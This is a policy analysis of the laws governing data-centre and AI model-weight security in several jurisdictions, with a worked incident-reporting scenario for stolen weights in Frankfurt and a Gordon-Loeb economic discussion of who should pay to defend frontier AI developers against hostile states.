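Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers data centres and cloud services that hold important data for governments or for other critical infrastructure. Operators must have a risk management programme for cyberattacks, dishonest staff, suppliers and physical hazards. They have 12 hours to report an incident that significantly disrupts an essential service and 72 hours to report a less serious one. An infrastructure company that stores its critical data with an outside provider must tell the provider that the data is critical. A contract may overlook this, and a landlord or cloud provider can't give special protection to data it does not know about.

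The Department of Home Affairs supervises the scheme. The penalty for a late incident report is less than A$100,000 for a company, which is small for a large cloud provider. But in a serious cyberattack, the government can order a company to act and, as a last resort, send in its own cyber specialists.

China requires operators to grade their computer systems on a five-level scale and protect them accordingly. Systems at higher levels are subject to more testing and police supervision. Under reporting rules that took effect in November 2025, operators must report a relatively serious incident to the Cyberspace Administration of China within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) from January 2026.

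Such short deadlines let the authorities warn others early. But within an hour, an operator may know little more than that something is wrong, and the engineers who understand the problem may have to stop working on it to write the report.

### The American patchwork

The United States has no general federal law on how to secure a data centre. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its main duties cannot start until CISA issues a final rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

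Once the rule takes effect, the companies it covers will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA has not announced a final decision on which companies the rule will cover, and many commenters asked for a narrower scope. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) suggests that meetings CISA held in June may indicate how the final rule will differ from the proposal. If a company fails to report, CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to go to court. The act provides no fine for a late report and does not require companies to meet any security standard.

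Government contracts require more. The Defense Department already requires many contractors to follow NIST standards and report incidents within 72 hours. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that similar rules for contractors across the government were close to completion in October 2026. These rules cover "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* says that NIST's guidance for AI data centres could also become binding through contracts, as NIST's supply-chain guide, SP 800-161, already has for some federal purchases. But a contract protects only what it covers, so a developer could keep its government work on a secure system and train its next model somewhere else.

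Export controls can impose conditions on sites abroad. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. It did not publish those requirements in detail, so outsiders can't compare them with the SL5 draft or any other standard.

The rules for exporting models are less settled. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. On 2 June 2026, an executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research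 group, argues that the administration's actions together amount to licensing.

In August, senators asked the administration what standards it uses to restrict a model's export or foreigners' access to it (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). If an American model is restricted, anyone who wants to run it in Frankfurt could need permission just to send its weights to a server there.

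### State laws and stolen weights

American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have each enacted on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, which includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. A developer may choose weak protections, but the public can see what it has promised.

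California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", so a spy agency could copy a company's best model and use it quietly for years without the company having to report it. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

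New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in March 2026, it largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Requiring a report only when a theft injures someone spares the states from handling minor breaches, which is reasonable for an emergency office. The rule is poorly suited to stolen model weights, because injuries may come long after the theft and investigators may never connect the two. A report at the time of the theft would let the government warn other developers.

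### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have suspended state laws on model development for three years.

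The FRONTIER Act has the clearest published provision on security. The July version would count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026). The bill's text, published by the same office as *The Frontier Act*, also counts unauthorised changes to the weights. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports and set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues write that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

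The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, but mentions no measures for model weights or data centres. The evaluators would add to the number of people with access to unreleased models, and someone would have to vet them. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, but it is less clear whether this would cover harm done by a thief running a stolen copy.

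Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval, based on checks by independent organisations, before releasing an advanced model. A regulator with that power could make good security a condition of approval. But a model's weights are worth stealing before release, so a check at that point could come too late to prevent theft.

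All three bills focus on developers, so a site operator would probably be affected only through its customers' contracts. Timing is also a problem, since most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028.

### An intruder in Frankfurt

Suppose an American developer runs a model on servers in Frankfurt. It rents the servers from a cloud provider, which leases the data hall from a site operator. An intruder logs in over the internet with a stolen password and copies the model's weights, the chats of private users in Germany, and files uploaded by a bank and a hospital.

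The cloud provider discovers the theft at 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026. It tells the developer 24 hours later, and the developer tells the bank and the hospital 24 hours after that. The table counts hours without applying special rules for weekends and holidays. It also includes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

| Party | Learns of the theft | Duty | Latest time for the first report |
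|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Perhaps never | None, because the intruder did not affect its building or services | None |
| Cloud provider | Monday 09:00 | NIS2: early warning within 24 hours, then a notification within 72 hours | Tuesday 09:00, then Thursday 09:00 |
| Developer, for users' chats | Tuesday 09:00 | GDPR: 72 hours | Friday 09:00 |
| Developer, for the weights | Tuesday 09:00 | Article 55 without undue delay; five days under the Code of Practice | Sunday 09:00 |
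| Bank | Wednesday 09:00 | DORA, if it classifies the incident as major: four hours after doing so, and at most 24 hours after learning of it | Thursday 09:00 |
| Hospital | Wednesday 09:00 | GDPR: 72 hours | Saturday 09:00 |

Each company's deadline starts when it learns of the theft. The data protection authority might therefore first hear about the hospital's files five days after the cloud provider discovered the intruder, even though everyone met their deadline. GDPR requires the companies that process data for the hospital to pass on the news "without undue delay", but it sets no limit in hours. A customer that wants a firm limit has to put one in its contract.

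If a technician steals a drive from a data centre, the site operator must report it within 24 hours because someone has misused physical access to its building. If an attacker exploits a flaw in a server's firmware, the Cyber Resilience Act also requires the manufacturer to report the attack within 24 hours of learning about it.

The developer might not owe any American authority a report. SB 53 would not require one because nobody has been hurt. The RAISE Act does not yet apply, and CIRCIA's rule is unfinished. However, if the developer is listed on a US stock exchange, a 2023 rule requires it to disclose the theft to investors within four business days of deciding that the theft is material. If the intruder reached data covered by a defence contract, the developer must tell the Defense Department within 72 hours.

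If the thieves had not taken the chats and the customers' files, the bank, the hospital and the data protection authorities would not be in the table either. If they had stolen only the weights, probably the developer's greatest loss, the only reports left would be the cloud provider's under NIS2 and the developer's to the EU's AI Office.

### Too many reports, and none at all

The developer in Frankfurt might have to file a third European report. NIS2 defines cloud computing broadly enough that a company selling access to a model over the internet could count as a cloud provider. The developer and the company it rents from would then both have to report the same intrusion under NIS2, possibly to authorities in different countries.

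American companies make the same complaint. Patrick Miller's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (Ampyx Cyber, 2026) describes how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rule around existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single portal where a company could file one report to several authorities.

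A shared form would save engineers time when they are busiest, but it would not help where no report is required. NIS2 does not count a data centre that a company runs purely for its own use as a data centre service. If a developer trained models at its own site near Frankfurt and sold them only outside Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act would not apply either, because the developer would not be offering them in the EU. Britain's bill avoids part of this gap by covering private sites of 10 megawatts or more.

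The law also leaves gaps in its coverage of sensor networks. A water company that fits sensors to its pumps comes under NIS2 if it is large enough, and the authorities can ask how it protects the sensor readings. A shop with cameras usually does not come under NIS2, although GDPR protects the people it films. A small private weather station might come under neither law, even if thousands of people or an AI model rely on its temperature readings.

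Some gaps in the law are deliberate. Lawmakers exempt small companies because compliance costs them proportionately more, and a false reading from a shop's freezer sensor endangers few people. Leaving out a large private training site is harder to defend, because the model weights there could be worth as much as those in a rented data hall.

### Enforcement so far

Most of these laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. In May 2025, the European Commission formally warned 19 member states, including Germany, that they had not fully written NIS2 into national law. Germany's law took effect in December 2025, more than a year late. No regulator appears to have announced a NIS2 fine against a cloud or data centre provider, or a fine for poor security under Article 55. The financial authorities do not appear to have imposed a DORA penalty on a critical supplier.

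California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied it. The dispute was about safeguards on the model's behaviour rather than the security of its weights.

Companies have paid fines and settlements under privacy and procurement law. In March 2025, Britain's data protection regulator fined Advanced Computer Software Group, a health service supplier, £3.07 million. Hackers had entered its systems through an account without multi-factor authentication and taken data about 79,404 people. It was the regulator's first fine under UK GDPR against a company that handled data on behalf of others, as cloud providers usually do. In May 2025, the defence contractor Raytheon and the company Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million, without admitting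 liability, to settle US allegations that Raytheon had not met security requirements in its government contracts.

Fines of this size may not change what providers do. In the earlier example of the stolen drive, searches cost the cloud provider $300,000 a year and saved it an average of only $80,000 by lowering the yearly chance of a theft by one percentage point. A $10 million fine after every theft would raise the saving to $180,000, still less than the cost. The fine would have to be at least $22 million to make the searches worthwhile, and higher if regulators punished only some thefts. Under the lowest maximum fine that NIS2 lets countries set, regulators could fine a provider that much only if its worldwide turnover exceeded about $1.1 billion.

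### The main rules compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The British row describes the bill as introduced.

| Law and status | Who it covers | Main security duty | First report | Supervisor | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2, in force through national laws | Medium and large companies in 18 sectors, including cloud and data centre providers | Manage cyber and physical risks | 24 hours | National authorities | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential entities |
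| EU: DORA, in force | Financial companies and their critical technology suppliers | Manage technology risks; critical suppliers accept oversight | Banks: 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, at most 24 hours after learning of it | National financial regulators; EU authorities for critical suppliers | Critical suppliers: 1% of average daily turnover, per day for six months |
| EU: AI Act, Article 55, in force | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 5 days for stolen weights under the code | European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
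| Britain: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not law by 10 September 2026 | Adds data centres from 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for a company's own use | Manage risks to the service | 24 hours | Ofcom for data centres | £17 million or 4% of turnover |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, in force | Data services for governments and critical infrastructure | Run a risk management programme | 12 hours for the most serious incidents | Department of Home Affairs | Under A$100,000 for a late report |
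| China: Cybersecurity Law and reporting rules, in force | Network operators in China | Protect systems according to their grade | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for others | Cyberspace Administration and police | 10 million yuan |
| US: CIRCIA, final rule pending | Critical infrastructure companies, scope unsettled | None beyond reporting | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | CISA | No fine for late reports; subpoena and court action |
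| California: SB 53, in force | Developers of frontier models | Large developers publish and follow a framework | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a framework | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

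## Who should pay for defence against a hostile state?

A developer could follow the EU's Code of Practice and still have its best model stolen by a foreign intelligence agency. Stopping such an agency would cost far more than stopping a criminal gang, and much of the benefit would go to people who neither own the company nor buy from it.

### Why a company may spend too little

When a spy copies a model's weights, the developer keeps its own copy and can still sell access to the model, so other people may lose more than the developer does. The thief's government could use the model to attack hospitals abroad, or to help its own companies catch up with every other developer. IAPS argues that private firms will probably underinvest in security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach, including the harm to national security and to competitors. Economists call a cost that falls on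 outsiders an externality.

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model of how much a company should spend on security. Let p be the chance of a breach without extra security, L the loss from a breach and z the extra spending. Suppose each further dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk, so that the chance of a breach falls to pe^(−kz). Here e is the constant 2.718 and k measures how well the spending works. The company's expected cost is

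z + pLe^(−kz)

If any spending is worthwhile, this cost is lowest when

z = ln(kpL)/k

Dividing the optimal spending by the expected loss, pL, gives ln(x)/x, where x is kpL. This fraction is at most 1/e, or about 37 percent, so the company should not spend more than that share of its expected loss, however effective its security is. Gordon and Loeb found the same limit for a second family of curves.

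A company with a 5 percent chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected loss of $50 million, so its ceiling on security spending is about $18 million. If society as a whole would lose $10 billion, the expected loss is $500 million and the ceiling is about $184 million.

The best amount is often well below the ceiling, as the table shows for the same company.

| Spending that halves the chance of a breach | Best for the company | Best for society |
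|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $8 million | $15 million |
| $13 million | $18 million | $62 million |
| $40 million | Nothing | $125 million |
| $130 million | Nothing | $184 million |

When security is cheap, a company acting in its own interest will go more than halfway to the level of security society would want. But defence against a state is probably expensive, and in that case the company does best by spending nothing extra.

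### Which assumptions matter

The 37 percent ceiling depends on security spending having smoothly diminishing returns. Suppose instead that a $40 million isolated building removes the whole 5 percent risk, and that a partly completed one removes none of it. The company would avoid an expected loss of $50 million, so it should spend the $40 million, which is 80 percent of that loss. Protection against states may often work like this, because a single forgotten connection can give an attacker a way into an otherwise isolated network.

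The model also depends on the probability of a breach, which nobody knows. At 1 percent, the company's spending ceiling would be under $4 million, and at 20 percent it would be about $74 million.

Attackers in the original model do not react to a company's defences, but a state can try harder or attack a less protected rival instead. If it steals a similar AI model from the rival, the first company's spending has protected the company but not society. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) models attackers who respond to what groups of firms spend.

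Other extensions of the original model take time into account. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, include the depreciation of security equipment and the return the money could have earned elsewhere. They find that owning such equipment costs less than the original model implies, which tends to justify buying more. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, allow for attacks that arrive in clusters.

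The gap between company and society remains in all these versions as long as outsiders bear part of the loss. The $1 billion and $10 billion figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for a frontier model, so the size of the gap is unknown.

### The levels developers have reached

Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined both developers' security, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic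 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report places sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of the company's current safeguards. The report adds that no frontier developer has good enough security for its most capable models. A company has little reason to understate its own security, so this admission is better evidence than the leaked assessments.

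Two years earlier, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no company met SL3. If the assessments are right, that may still be true of these two companies.

### What higher levels would cost

Hardly any cost figures are public. Leading developers do not publish detailed security budgets, and the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes some of its requirements as major departures from current practice but does not estimate their cost. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on security, but outsiders cannot check this.

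Under the draft's two-person rule, keeping one post staffed day and night takes 17,520 working hours a year, or about ten employees. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, twenty posts would cost roughly $40 million a year, less than half a percent of the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a one-gigawatt site.

Rosen says that better security would require companies to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can see, and that these steps could slow development. Slower work could easily cost more than walls and guards. If the safeguards made the same site 1 percent less productive, the loss would be $85 million a year. The price of walls and guards is therefore probably not the main obstacle.

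Isolation may become cheaper, though. Thiergart and colleagues expect a developer close to fully automating AI research to get more of its value from using models internally than from selling access to them. The developer would then lose less revenue by running a site with no internet connection.

The decision about who pays is also urgent, because companies are building data centres now. IAPS notes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it once a data centre is finished.

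### The case for binding rules

Competition is a good reason to compel all developers at once. A developer may fall behind if it is the only one to isolate its network, but it loses much less ground if its rivals must do the same. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* said in February 2025 that the company's adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Neuberger said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

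Belfield would start by requiring developers to tell the government how they protect their models, then tighten the rules as models become more dangerous. Governments could let only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. He expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what developers spend on frontier development.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that US agencies sort models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which looks optimistic because NIST took a year to finalise its draft overlay for supercomputers.

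Mandatory reporting would cost much less than new buildings. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after the 2023 breach of its messaging system because it judged that the hacker was acting alone. That judgement may have been correct, but an intelligence agency is better placed than a company to recognise a foreign spy. A legal framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would count the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident in itself, whereas California's law requires a death or injury.

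Sceptics can reasonably answer that no one has yet shown that an SL5 training site works. A law passed now might make every developer buy the same expensive measures before anyone knows which of them stop attacks by a state.

### The case for government help

Companies cannot buy every protection they might need against a hostile state. Thiergart and colleagues call their five-level staff screening the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, yet they doubt that private vetting suffices for SL5. Companies also cannot arrest anyone. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that in October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi national whom OpenAI had allegedly discovered to be a spy. The allegation is unproven, but only a government could take the case further.

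In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the US government should treat the security of frontier developers as its own national security responsibility. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Belfield expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies, especially at SL4 and SL5. Air defence is the clearest example of protection that companies cannot provide themselves.

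Public money could also fund research. If someone designs an accelerator that does not leak radio signals, every buyer benefits, so no single developer has a reason to pay the whole cost. IAPS proposes funding this research through DARPA, the US military's research agency, starting with two new programme managers for the security of AI hardware and its supply chain.

The United States already divides the work in a similar way for nuclear power. Plant operators pay for armed guards who must be able to defeat a defined group of attackers, but a long-standing federal rule exempts operators from having to protect their plants against attack by an enemy state. AI regulation modelled on the nuclear rules would therefore leave that defence to the government.

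Critics object to taxpayers subsidising some of the world's richest companies. Charging these companies fees could address much of that objection, and the US nuclear regulator already recovers most of its budget from the companies it oversees. A harder objection to address is that vetting researchers also gives the government power over who may do the research. Many researchers are foreign citizens, whom a clearance system might exclude. An American agency can also do little for a site in another country unless the host government agrees.

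### The case for voluntary standards

Supporters of voluntary standards point out that attackers change their methods faster than legislators can amend a law, while a company can change its defences in a week. They also want a market to reward good security. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* quotes the US Department of Homeland Security's argument that insurers could offer more cover to firms that take preventive measures and base premiums on how well each firm protects itself. A recognised standard would help by letting a developer show investors, insurers and customers how secure it is.

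Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a related pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Anthropic also accepted a cost that no law required when it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Leaving a one-gigawatt site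 idle for six weeks would cost about $1 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, though a company can use its chips for other work in the meantime. Amodei considers the lost time substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay shows that a company will sometimes pay for protection that the simple model predicts it would skip. Rivals may not follow, however, and Amodei himself asks for legislation in the same essay. His five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Security against theft is not one of the five, though an audit could include it.

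Market pressure has two further weaknesses here. Job candidates can compare published policies, but companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret. Insurers care about the claims they may have to pay, so in the earlier example an insurer might push the company towards the best spending for a $1 billion loss, but nobody would claim for the other $9 billion. Many policies also exclude acts of war.

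The warning about large firms deserves more weight. An illustration in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about AI regulation in general, shows "rules only the biggest can afford" as a moat that keeps start-ups away from the leading companies. The $40 million for guards would be a tiny share of the cost of a one-gigawatt site, but 40 percent of a start-up's $100 million budget. A threshold can spare small firms, and Anthropic suggests setting one at $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending. But a clever small company might still train a model that a state wants to steal.

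### The case for spending on recovery

States also break into each other's most sensitive systems, and IAPS accepts that this happens often. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. If governments vetted AI researchers, the vetting files would be a target too.

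If even the best-funded defenders fail, it may be wiser to limit the damage than to try to prevent every breach. In the earlier example, cutting society's loss from $10 billion to $8 billion is worth $100 million, as much as lowering the chance of a breach from 5 percent to 4 percent. Distant backups are a good way to limit the damage from sabotage, and most cost far less than an SL5 building.

Backups don't help against theft, because no one can take back a stolen copy of the weights. After a theft, a developer can replace its keys, find out how the intruder got in and warn others. It can also train a better model, which makes the stolen one less valuable over time. But a dangerous model in hostile hands remains dangerous until people's defences can counter it.

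A site that forces an attacker to spend $1 billion instead of $10 million will face fewer attempts, even if some succeed. Past breaches of government systems therefore don't prove that prevention is wasted.

### Facts and fairness

Better evidence could settle several of these disagreements. Others would remain even if everyone agreed on the evidence.

| Disagreement | Kind | What could settle it |
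|---|---|---|
| Would SL4 or SL5 measures stop a state? | Fact | Government teams that attack real sites and publish summaries |
| How much do the measures slow research? | Fact | Developers' records from isolated networks |
| Do insurers and customers reward better security? | Fact | Premiums and contracts before and after a developer improves |
| Should shareholders or taxpayers pay for protecting everyone else? | Fairness | A political decision |
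| May an employer reject researchers because of their foreign ties? | Fairness, within the law | A political decision |
| Should small developers meet the same standard? | Both | Evidence on what states want to steal, then a choice between security and competition |

The Gordon–Loeb model does not settle whether taxpayers should pay, because society's spending ceiling is $184 million whoever pays. One view is that a company which creates a dangerous target, and profits from it, should pay to protect it, as a factory pays to control its pollution. The opposite view is that the government should pay, because people pay taxes partly for defence against foreign states, and ordinary businesses are not billed separately for the air force.

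Who pays affects how companies behave. A developer that gets free military protection has less reason to avoid building in a region at war, but one that has to pay for all of it may decide that protection against states is not worth buying.
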